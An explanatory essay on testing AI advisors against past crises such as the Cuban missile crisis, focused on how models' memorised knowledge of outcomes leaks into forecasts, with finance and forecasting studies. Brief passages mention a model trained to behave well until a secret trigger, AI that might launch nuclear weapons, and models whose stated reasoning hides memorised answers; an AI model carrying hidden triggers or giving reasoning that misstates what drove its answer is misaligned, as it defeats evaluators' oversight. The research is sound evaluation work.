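# Testing AI strategic advisors on historical crises, and the problem of models that already know the outcome

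## What would it mean to test an AI advisor on a past crisis?

In a backtest, an evaluator asks a system about a past situation as if it were the present and scores the answers against what happened later. Investors have long tested trading rules this way, and researchers now test language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly on short factual forecasts. A more ambitious proposal is to backtest strategic advice. A head of government who consults an AI system in a crisis cannot quickly tell whether the advice is good, because the consequences come after the decision. The outcomes of past crises are already known, so in principle evaluators could use those crises to test an advisor on hard decisions before anyone relies on it.

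To test an AI advisor on the Cuban missile crisis, an evaluator could give it the file President Kennedy had on 16 October 1962, when he had just learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The file would include aerial photographs, intelligence estimates and diplomatic cables. Kennedy's options were to bomb the missile sites, invade, blockade the island or approach Moscow privately. The advisor would have to state what was likely to follow from each option and then recommend one. The evaluator would compare its answers with the historical record.

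Any such test has four parts: the model, the information package (the documents that represent what the president knew), the question and the grader. Knowledge of the outcome can enter through each of them. The model was trained on decades of histories and memoirs that tell how the crisis ended. Whoever assembles the package draws on an archive that historians have already sorted by what turned out to matter. The question contains a hint if the evaluator chose or worded it with the outcome in mind. And a grader who knows that the Soviet Union backed down after a blockade will tend to judge advice to blockade as wise.

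The as-of date is the past date from which the system must reason, using no later information. Here it is 16 October 1962. The training cutoff is the date of the latest text in the model's training data. Leakage is information from after the as-of date reaching the system's answer by any route. If the cutoff falls before the as-of date, the model itself can't be a source of leakage, and only the package, the question and the grader need checking. A current model's cutoff falls some six decades after the missile crisis, so the model must be treated as a possible source too.

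A model's stated training cutoff is approximate, which is a problem for tests on recent crises. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied having any later knowledge. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as the cutoff instead.

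The same paper has good examples of leakage through documents and questions. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had reason to look up before the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, a present-day search engine ranked them. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports pervasive leakage in an audit of Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 resolved questions.

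A question can also reveal its own outcome, in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator puts the same question to a model in 2025. A model that knows the date of the test can rule out "yes", because the evaluator already has an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed little or no forecasting for similar reasons. The missile crisis is an extreme case. If someone asks in 2026 whether it will end in a general nuclear war, the fact that they are alive to ask more or less shows that it didn't.

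### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the advisor gives a probability of 0.7 that the Soviet Union will remove its missiles by the end of the year. The Soviet Union did, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the missiles had stayed, the score would have been 0.7² = 0.49. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a natural baseline for a forecaster with no information about the outcome.

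The squaring has a purpose. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the average score over many such events is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by stating its honest probability. The second term comes from chance, and no skill can reduce it. It is largest for events with even odds and small for rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine fifty coin-toss questions mixed with fifty about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but is useless on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who is clueless about the rare events but moderately good on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, which is the better score. People who want strategic advice care about rare disasters, so an average Brier score may reward the wrong advisor.

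A single crisis is weak evidence of how well an advisor judges risk. Suppose one advisor put the chance of nuclear war in October 1962 at 1% and another put it at 30%. There was no war, so their Brier scores (the squared error of each forecast, where lower is better) are 0.0001 and 0.09. The first advisor scores far better, but the second may have judged the danger correctly, since an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen. A model that remembers the outcome can also answer 1%, and it would get the same score as one that reached 1% by assessing the risk.

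*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested how well language models could forecast the later course of a computer strategy game. The models could not have read about the outcome, because the software had generated it for the test. On yes-or-no questions, nine models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, where lower is better. The weakest would have done better by answering 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25. A score close to zero on a famous crisis is therefore a reason to suspect that the model already knew the outcome.

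### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and recommendations

The advisor's reply to Kennedy contains answers of different kinds, and an evaluator can check only some of them. An evaluator can check a plain forecast, such as whether Soviet missiles will still be in Cuba at the end of the year, against what happened. The reply also contains a conditional forecast about whether Soviet forces will move against West Berlin if the United States bombs the missile sites. Kennedy did not bomb the sites, so nobody saw what would have followed. The reply's recommendation, "Blockade, do not bomb," rests on comparing the course of events that took place with several that did not.

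A forecast of what would follow a blockade can be checked, because Kennedy ordered one and what followed is on record. But once an option is known to have been chosen, a forecast conditional on it is an ordinary forecast. It helps to rank the options only alongside equally good forecasts for the others, which can't be checked because those options were never tried.

To advise a president on an air strike, an AI needs to estimate how likely war would be if he were to order one. This differs from the probability of war given that one sees him order a strike, because he may have just received alarming news that would raise the odds of war whatever he did. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to make decisions, argues that this makes even flawless conditional probabilities the wrong basis for a decision. In the standard notation, which Lee and colleagues use, P(Y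 | X) is the chance of Y when one observes X, and P(Y | do(X)), which advice requires, is the chance of Y when someone steps in and makes X happen.

Lee and colleagues use a game to test predictions about what would have happened if something had been different. They copy a saved game, change one thing (they tried switching a civilisation's form of government and adding 500 gold to its treasury), let the software play on, and score the forecasts against what happens in the altered game. This is less realistic than a real crisis because the opponents follow fixed rules, and the researchers warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to adaptive, human-like adversaries. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, took a similar approach to improving analysts' answers to questions of the form "what if actor X had done Y?" Since nobody can re-run history, its FOCUS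 programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, gives a discouraging example of expert judgment about what would have happened if history had gone differently (Tetlock, 2015). He had asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would have, and liberals thought it probably would not. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure it. An evaluator who relies on experts to say what an air strike on Cuba would have led to risks scoring the advisor on whether it shares their politics.

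A system with a good record on plain forecasts deserves some additional trust on conditional ones. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) examines the same problem with loans, where a lender sees how a loan turned out at the interest rate it charged but never at another rate. The paper treats accuracy on outcomes that did occur as necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting a model about outcomes that did not occur.

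A recommendation depends on value judgments as well as predictions. In the textbook form, the advisor calculates, for each option *a*, the sum over possible outcomes *o* of P(o | do(a)) × V(o), where V(o) is the value the president puts on outcome *o*, and recommends the option with the highest total. Two advisors could agree on every probability and still disagree about Cuba, because one minds a lasting Soviet base more and the other minds a small risk of nuclear war more. An evaluator can ask whether the advisor took the president's aims seriously, but can't use the historical record to establish the correct V.

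### Why anyone wants such tests

Much of the current interest goes back to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman expects AI systems to become very good at questions now left to subjective judgment, such as the intentions of foreign governments. He then asks how the people who stand to benefit from the advice could know that they can trust it when the stakes are high. If an official asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, which makes it, and the answer suits OpenAI, the official has reason to doubt the answer and no obvious way to resolve the doubt. Shulman thinks this problem is very important. He goes through the covid-19 pandemic stage by stage and argues that credible AI advisors would have brought earlier containment and far more spending on vaccines, partly because politicians could have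 cited the advice to deflect blame.

Later in the interview, he suggests taking a model trained only on old data, teaching it good methods for reasoning from that data, and checking whether it forecasts large events it has not seen. His most demanding example is whether a system with the data available in 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics. Passing such tests would justify some trust in those methods on questions where no answer is available.

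Shulman acknowledges that there is only one history to test on, and that its events are connected. If developers place a model in 2002 and train it on whether a recession came in 2008, they also teach it something about later unemployment and health, so the answers to those questions are "spoiled" and no longer test it. Forecasts about the world economy provide very little independent data compared with forecasts about the separate lives of a million workers, which would be nearly independent of each other. He also points out that a developer could train a model to behave well until it meets a secret trigger, and that outsiders would at present struggle to detect this. A backtest would help little, since the historical data might not contain the trigger.

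Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of research projects by Lukas Finnveden, sets out the proposal more fully. Finnveden credits Shulman with many of the ideas. His central claim is that we can control what an AI has seen far more easily than what a human has seen. Any competent scholar of foreign policy has heard of the missile crisis, but researchers could in principle build a model that has not. They could then hold back a set of questions and test which ways of training and prompting the model lead to right answers on matters it has never encountered. A footnote suggests predicting the events of 2030 from the data of 2020. Success would be evidence that the model reasons well and reports honestly, because a systematic slant should make it less accurate.

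A follow-up essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), extends the period. Finnveden would like to see a competent model that has seen nothing from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300, and to use it to study long-range forecasting. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar proposal under the name "vintage" models. Finnveden admits that dating old text reliably is harder than it looks. The more serious error is to mistake a new document for an old one, which can expose the model to later events, whereas the opposite mistake only leaves it with slightly less training data.

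A model without hindsight would still have other faults, and the test is partly meant to find them. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on the doctrines and procedures of the day might have decided to launch nuclear weapons in 1962, or during one of two alarms in 1983. This is speculation, but a backtest on a model that doesn't know the outcome could settle it.

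Informal versions of this test are easy to run. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, for a national security adviser's memo on joining Israel in an attack on Iran, based on public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. The cutoff date was only an instruction in the prompt, so it would not have stopped Claude from using any later information available to it.

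### How much testing exists

Very little published research appears to evaluate AI in foreign policy. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, a workshop paper from July, Pozniak and Sania (2026) searched for such work in 79,954 records dated between January 2018 and April 2026. A program first matched titles and abstracts against lists of terms. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, then assessed 1,370 of the records, including 500 drawn at random from those the program had excluded, to check for missed work. The model classified 413 as broadly relevant, mostly work on cyber operations, information operations or generic bargaining. After a check by hand, 12 remained. Five deal directly with statecraft, including studies of escalation in simulated crises and of bias about disputed territories. The other seven use games as stand-ins, mainly the board game *Diplomacy*.

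The proportion, about 0.015%, means little because most of the records come from general AI research, which nobody would expect to mention foreign policy. The count of twelve is more informative, though it is probably somewhat low, since the screen did not cover full texts and governments may run classified tests. The random check found no missed paper of the strict kind.

Pozniak and Sania also explain why there is so little work in this field. Foreign policy is hard to represent because, unlike a board game, it has no fixed list of moves, and negotiators can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. The truth is hard to infer because states hide and misstate their preferences, and no one can observe how the alternatives to a decision would have turned out. Success is hard to specify because a government wants security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own survival at once.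 Backtesting on a real crisis makes the situation easier to represent, since history supplies the details. It also helps somewhat with inferring what is true, since archives eventually reveal some of what the other side was hiding, but it doesn't make success any easier to specify.

They propose testing bounded tasks instead of asking whether a model is good at foreign policy. Graders would check whether a menu of options covers the trade-offs, stays within the law and includes alternatives that do not escalate. For a warning of escalation, they would check whether the stated probabilities are accurate and supported by the evidence. An evaluator could apply most of this to the file of 16 October without deciding whether Kennedy was right.

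Two papers outside the twelve replay the Cuban missile crisis itself, and they take a different approach. *From Script to Stage* (2025) has AI agents play the United States and the Soviet Union through the thirteen days, and scores them on how closely their actions and the final outcome match history. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) treats the crisis as a game between models and reports that 93% of all paths ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. Any current model was trained on text describing how the crisis ended, so a match may be recall. Matching history is also the wrong target for an advisor, because a system that found a better course than Kennedy's would lose marks for it.

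## How does knowledge of the future distort tests in finance?

Finance researchers met this problem early because they judge trading strategies by backtesting, which means running them on past data. A backtest is worthless if it uses information that was not available at the time, for instance if a trading rule buys shares in January based on accounts that the company did not publish until March. This error is called look-ahead bias, and it is much harder to remove from language models. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) points out that a model trained in 2024 may already encode how shares moved between 2018 and 2020. One remedy is to train a new model for each as-of date, using only data available by then, but Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, consider this too expensive for the largest models.

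The older kind of look-ahead bias comes from the data a researcher supplies, but a language model's answer can be contaminated by its training even when that data is clean. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained on nothing later might classify the article's tone as optimistic, while a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash might classify it as negative. Even asking a model to list the risks mentioned in a 2007 document is unsafe, because what the model counts as a risk reflects which worries came true. Lopez-Lira and his colleagues regard tasks such as extracting names, dates and reported figures as mostly safe, since the right answer doesn't depend on what happened next.

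### Events that nobody could have predicted

To tell memory from skill, Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, ask about things that no amount of skill could have predicted. They write an outcome as

Y = μ(X) + ε,

where X is the text the model receives, μ(X) is the best possible forecast from what was known at the time, and ε is the part that nobody could have foreseen. An honest forecast can't be correlated with ε. If a model's forecasts are correlated with it, the model is using later information.

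Their first experiment used earnings calls, in which a company's managers present quarterly results to investors. They drew 1,000 calls at random from September to November 2019 and gave the opening of each to Llama 2 70B, a Meta model whose training text runs well past those months. They told the model to predict the company's risks for 2020 using only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. When the researchers left out the restriction on later information, the rate was 12.2%.

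An answer can also draw on the pandemic without naming the disease. To look for this, Sarkar and Vafa repeated the exercise with calls from autumn 2018 and asked about risks for 2019. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers, against 8.0% of the answers about 2020. When they added "supply chain" to the search terms, the rates were 19.7% for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020. A grader reading a single answer would have no reason to suspect a warning about supply chains, because it looks like ordinary good judgment.

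In the second experiment, the model had to pick the winners of elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. For each of 732 races, it received the biographies of the two leading candidates and an instruction to use only information from before election day. Political scientists commonly treat the result of a very close race as a coin toss. In races decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote, the model still picked the winner 70–80% of the time.

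I would put more weight on the earnings calls than on the biographies. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and the paper doesn't specify whether they were the versions available before each election. A page edited afterwards could have revealed the winner, so the leak may have come from the documents rather than the model. The earnings calls don't have this problem, because that evidence rests on a term that did not exist when the managers spoke.

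Both tests can detect knowledge of the future but cannot rule it out, because a model that avoids the term "COVID-19" in a forecast set in 2019 may still be using what it knows. Llama 2 is also an old model, and a more capable one might avoid the term while its forecasts benefited just as much. Removing the company's name from the text doesn't reliably help either, since GPT-4 could still name the company in 70% of a sample of 100 calls.

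### What a model remembers about the economy

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured memory more directly. They asked GPT-4o, whose training cutoff they put at October 2023, for economic figures on particular dates, with no information to reason from. They also showed it all the front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, about nine per issue, and asked for the date.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
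|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate (average error) | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| US GDP growth (average error) | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close (average error) | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Year of a day's headlines | 98% correct | 29% correct |
| Exact date of a day's headlines | 47% correct | 8% correct |

The figures before the cutoff cover more than thirty years, including 8,488 trading days for the share index, and nobody could produce them by economic reasoning.

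Recall was better for recent years and for large companies. Over roughly the ten years before the cutoff, the average error in recalled month-end share prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest. One would expect this pattern if a model memorizes best what people wrote about most.

Results like these are easy to misread when the prompt includes context. When the model was given the S&P 500's closing values for the two previous days, its average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The errors are close because yesterday's value is already a good guess at today's. The direction of the move is more revealing, because the model got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after.

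The researchers argue from this that scores on past data give no information about forecasting ability, which is a stronger claim than that the scores are too high. Let Y* be the answer the model would have given if its training had stopped at the as-of date. A backtest is meant to reveal Y*, but it only shows the answer of a model also trained on later data. If that answer is right, the model may have forecast well or remembered the outcome. If it is wrong, the model may have made a forecasting error, or it may know the outcome and be imitating what people believed at the time. Every possible value of Y* is therefore consistent with any answer the test produces, so Y* is what econometricians call "not identified".

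The argument is valid, but it assumes that the researcher knows nothing about what the model has memorized, and researchers often know something. For example, GPT-4o's answer about the S&P 500 in March 2020 is probably more suspect than its answer about a tiny company that no newspaper covered. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, in *Large Language Models* (2024), are more hopeful, and think economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. But according to *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check that a test is free of leakage.

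Many researchers resort to comparing scores from before and after the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that the later sample is usually too small to reveal even a large difference. Their own test of GDP growth had only six quarters after the cutoff. Sarkar and Vafa add that one period may simply be harder to predict than another, so accuracy can fall without leakage or hold steady despite it.

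### The Lookahead Propensity test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, try to replace that comparison with a test that uses only data from before the cutoff. The test measures how strongly a model remembers each case, then checks whether its forecasts are better on the cases it remembers. The details here follow the June 2026 version, which uses Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model with a December 2023 cutoff.

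The procedure begins with a recall query. The researchers give the model a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They don't show it any news. Before a language model produces a word it assigns a probability to every candidate, and the researchers read off the probabilities of these three. They define the Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, as

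LAP = P(up) + P(down).

A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it declines to answer. On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose as much as 318%. Given only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

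The researchers ran this query for 91,357 headlines about 1,587 American companies, published between 2012 and 2023. The average LAP was 0.41. It reached about 0.88 in 2020, when prices swung sharply and news coverage was heavy. For dates in 2024, after the model's cutoff, the highest value across 7,806 queries was below 0.0001. Part of this drop may come from the model having learned to decline questions about dates past its cutoff, but the timing is consistent with LAP reflecting what the model has read.

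A high LAP shows only that the model is confident, so Gao and colleagues tested whether its answers were right by checking if P(up) − P(down) predicted the actual return. It did so only in the half of the sample with higher LAP. In that half, going from an even split to certainty of "up" was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. About half of the returns in the sample were moves of more than 1%, so accurate memory would have produced a figure several times larger. On many ordinary days, unlike in the Kodak case, the model's confident answer must have been little better than a guess.

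The next step is to find out whether these memories affect forecasts. The researchers model a contaminated forecast as

forecast = μ(X) + γ · L · ε,

where ε is again the unforeseeable part of the outcome. L is how much the model remembers about the case, for which LAP stands in, and γ is how far it lets such memories into its forecasts. Subtracting the outcome, μ(X) + ε, leaves an error of −(1 − γL)ε. If γ is zero, memory makes no difference to the error. If γ is positive, the error shrinks as L grows, so the model looks most skilful on the cases it remembers best.

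To test for this, they showed the model each headline, asked whether the news was good, neutral or bad for the share price, and scored the answer as +1, 0 or −1. They then fitted the regression

next-day return = a · answer + b · LAP + c · (answer × LAP) + company and date effects.

The coefficient c measures how much more strongly the model's answer predicts returns when it remembers the case, and a positive value indicates contamination. The estimates were a = 0.141 and c = 0.162. When the model doesn't remember the day, an answer one step better (good instead of neutral, for example) goes with a return 0.141 percentage points higher, and this more than doubles to 0.303 when it certainly does. The t-statistic of c, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, was 3.64, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. When LAP is one standard deviation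 higher, the answer's predictive power is higher by 32% of its average.

In the second application, the model read the beginnings of earnings calls and predicted whether each company would raise or cut its capital expenditure, meaning spending on things like buildings and equipment. The researchers compared its answers with actual spending two quarters later, across 106,994 company-quarters from 2006 to 2020. Memory again made the forecasts look better, but by less. A typical difference in LAP added 12% to the answer's predictive power, and the t-statistic was only 2.01.

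As a check, both tests were repeated on data from after the cutoff, and c was not distinguishable from zero in either. This is weaker support than it sounds, because LAP hardly varies after the cutoff, which leaves the regression little variation from which to estimate c. In the same check, the model's answers about headlines predicted returns better in 2024 than before. An answer one step more favorable went with a return 0.44 percentage points higher, against 0.21 in the earlier data. Anyone who had compared only the two periods would have concluded that there was no leakage.

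The test assumes that the unforeseeable part of returns is equally large whether or not the model remembers the day. But LAP was highest in 2020, when prices swung most, and good news may well move a share price further in a volatile market. This alone could make c positive even if memory contributed nothing, and the check on 2024 can't rule it out. The test also detects only whether γ is above zero, not how large it is. *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) identifies the open question as how much of the apparent skill is due to contamination. Anyone hoping to subtract leakage from a score would need to know this.

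### How much profit disappears

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measures the distortion in investment returns. The test uses AI Hedge Fund, an open-source program in which several copies of a language model act as analysts, a risk manager and a portfolio manager. At the start of each month, they divide a simulated portfolio among five shares: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. Benhenda ran the test over two six-month periods, April to September 2021 and July to December 2024. He chose them because holding the five shares throughout would have earned almost the same return in each, 25.3% and 24.8%.

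The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, with a cutoff of December 2023, and DeepSeek 3.2, whose cutoff he gives as July 2024. The training data for all three could cover 2021 but little or nothing of the second half of 2024. For comparison, he added several mechanical trading rules and Pitinf, a family of commercial models that the vendor designed to contain no information from after January 2020. The table shows how many percentage points each return was above or below the return from holding the shares.

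| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary models would have looked like very good traders in a test on 2021. Their excess return fell by between 15 and 22 points in a period their training data did not cover, and two of the three did worse than an investor who did nothing.

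The exact sizes of these falls call for some caution, because random weights, which involve no memory, also lost 10 points between the two periods. A large part of such a fall can therefore come from the market. Five technology shares and two half-years are too little data to separate the causes precisely, and Benhenda calls the work a proof of concept. The larger Llama lost less than the smaller one, which does not fit his argument that bigger models suffer more because they memorise more. The comparison with Pitinf is the best evidence that memory matters, although it relies on a vendor's proprietary models. Academic groups are now building models of this kind, including *DatedGPT* (2026) and those in Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*.

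Li and colleagues developed a method to reduce the influence of what a model has memorised while it answers. In tests on five models, it cut average past returns by up to 67%, depending on the model, but barely changed the three larger models' returns in 2025, after their training. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites FINSABER, a testing framework whose developers found that much of the excess return credited to language models disappears once tests control for look-ahead bias and for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that stayed in business.

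### From share prices to crises

An evaluator could run the recall query on any crisis by giving a model the country and date and asking what happened next. A model is certain to remember the outcome of the missile crisis. If GPT-4o remembers large companies better than small ones, and Llama gives a definite answer most often about 2020, then models must remember an event covered by so many books especially well. The regression needs cases that the model doesn't remember to compare with those it does, and a set of famous crises contains hardly any. Obscure crises would be more useful, if their records are good enough.

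The regression also needs many cases. Gao and colleagues used over 90,000 headlines and obtained a t-statistic of 3.64. A t-statistic grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so an effect of the same relative strength in a set of 100 crises would give about 0.12, which is far too small to detect. Leakage is probably much stronger for a famous crisis than for a typical share price, so the real figure may be higher, but researchers can't rely on that. Finance researchers can also wait a few months for thousands of new outcomes that aren't in any existing model's training data, whereas new crises are much rarer.

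A model may know how a period went even when a recall query finds no memory of a particular outcome. In the earnings-call data, the average LAP for 2008, the year of the financial crisis, was higher than in most other years but still only about 0.045, because the model usually declined to say whether a given company's spending rose or fell in a given quarter. But it had surely read that a deep recession followed the banking collapse, and that would help it predict spending at almost any company. Likewise, a model might have no memory of a particular cable from October 1962 but still be influenced in reading it by knowing how the Cuban missile crisis ended.

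Sarkar and Vafa's approach transfers best to historical crises, because one detail that was unavailable at the time is enough to indicate a leak. Kennedy announced his blockade on 22 October under the name "quarantine". If an advisor working from the 16 October file recommends a "quarantine" of Cuba, the word probably came from its training data. An evaluator could list such terms and facts for each crisis and search the answers for them. Leaks that resemble the supply-chain warnings will be harder to catch. Historians have spent sixty years explaining why the blockade worked, so a model can repeat their reasons without using any word that was unavailable to Kennedy.

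## Can a current model be made to ignore what it knows?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use no information from after the as-of date. Researchers call the result simulated ignorance, to distinguish it from the true ignorance of a model whose training text contains nothing about the outcome. If the instruction worked, an evaluator could test any current model on any well-documented crisis with almost no extra work.

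*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the nine, so every model had probably read the answer. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none had. Each model answered under four conditions, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. If the instruction worked, models given it would do about equally well on both sets.

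The models did much better on the older set. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score overall. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. The researchers suggest that elections and wars receive so much coverage that the memory is harder to suppress. If so, the missile crisis is close to the worst case for this instruction, because it has been covered so heavily.

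Part of the 52% may not be leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate leakage from recency (legitimate knowledge that varies with distance from the cutoff). This design should also make the newer questions harder for a model that obeys the instruction, because it would be forecasting from January 2023 and those questions resolved in 2025, at least two years ahead. Metaculus users found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they made their forecasts soon after each question opened.

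Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this difficulty. The questions came from the last quarter of 2024, before the cutoff the researchers give for DeepSeek-V3.2 (January 2025) but after GPT-5.1's (September 2024). DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have read about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from knowing the answers.

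### Clean reasoning and leaked forecasts

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* used another model to check the reasoning for facts from after the date limit. With the instruction in place, the check found none in 98.8% of the answers from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, and none in 98.2% of the answers from other models. The reasoning models still had the larger gap between old and new questions. The gap was 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others when they answered directly, and 0.097 and 0.067 when they reasoned step by step.

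Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The instruction can stop the model from stating the outcome, but the memory can still affect which precedents it mentions, how heavily it weighs them and what probability it gives. The model's written reasoning doesn't record everything that influenced its answer. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, which they did not, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough anchor, and answered 4%. A good analyst might also have gone below 10%, and we can't tell from the reasoning whether the model did so from judgment or from memory.

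*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch between the knowledge a model claims to have and the knowledge it uses. The test used multiple-choice questions about past inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each possible value appeared in two options, one stating that the model already knew the outcome and the other that it did not. When the prompt told GPT-5 to answer as of a date just before the outcome, the share of answers claiming knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

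Instructions to ignore a fact work better when the question asks about that fact directly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), three models changed their answers as instructed about 82.5% of the time on such questions, but only 19.2% when a later event had merely affected the answer. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020. The pandemic delayed them to 2021, so an answer of 2021 counts as a failure.

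Reasoning models did far better on this test. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, against roughly 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. This is compatible with the negative result in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, because the tasks are different. A model that knows about the postponement can work out what someone in 2018 would have said and say that. Forecasts of uncertain events and advice to a president have no such agreed answer to imitate.

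Better wording helps somewhat. According to *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), models leak less later information when the prompt explicitly bans it than when the prompt uses a phrase such as "Assume today is May 1, 2009". In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B restate its date limit and then recall a relevant fact from before that date. They tested this on 900 events since the thirteenth century, with the date limit set at or before the year of each event, and asked only whether the event had ever occurred. Success rose from 72% to 90%, so the model still failed one time in ten on a very simple question.

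Including the date in the instruction can itself prompt a model to recall what it knows about the period. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models monthly economic data as originally published, with and without the date, and asked for predictions. In all six models from the 2026 generation, adding the date made predictions for crisis months more pessimistic relative to calm years. When Jia put a false date on the data, the pessimism depended on the false date rather than the true one. An evaluator who tells an advisor that it is October 1962 may therefore be prompting it to recall the Cuban Missile Crisis.

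### Checking every claim

A stricter approach is to check the reasoning claim by claim. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a system called TimeSPEC that does this. A model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. The system then splits the reasons into single factual claims, works out when each could first have been publicly known, and discards any that are too late. If it discards any, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. Finally, the model makes its forecast from the question and the surviving claims.

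To measure leakage, the researchers estimate how much each claim influences the forecast. They show the model different combinations of claims and record how the forecast changes. Leakage is the share of the total influence that comes from claims dated after the as-of date. For example, if a forecast is based on two claims with influences of 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first is dated after the as-of date, leakage is 75%.

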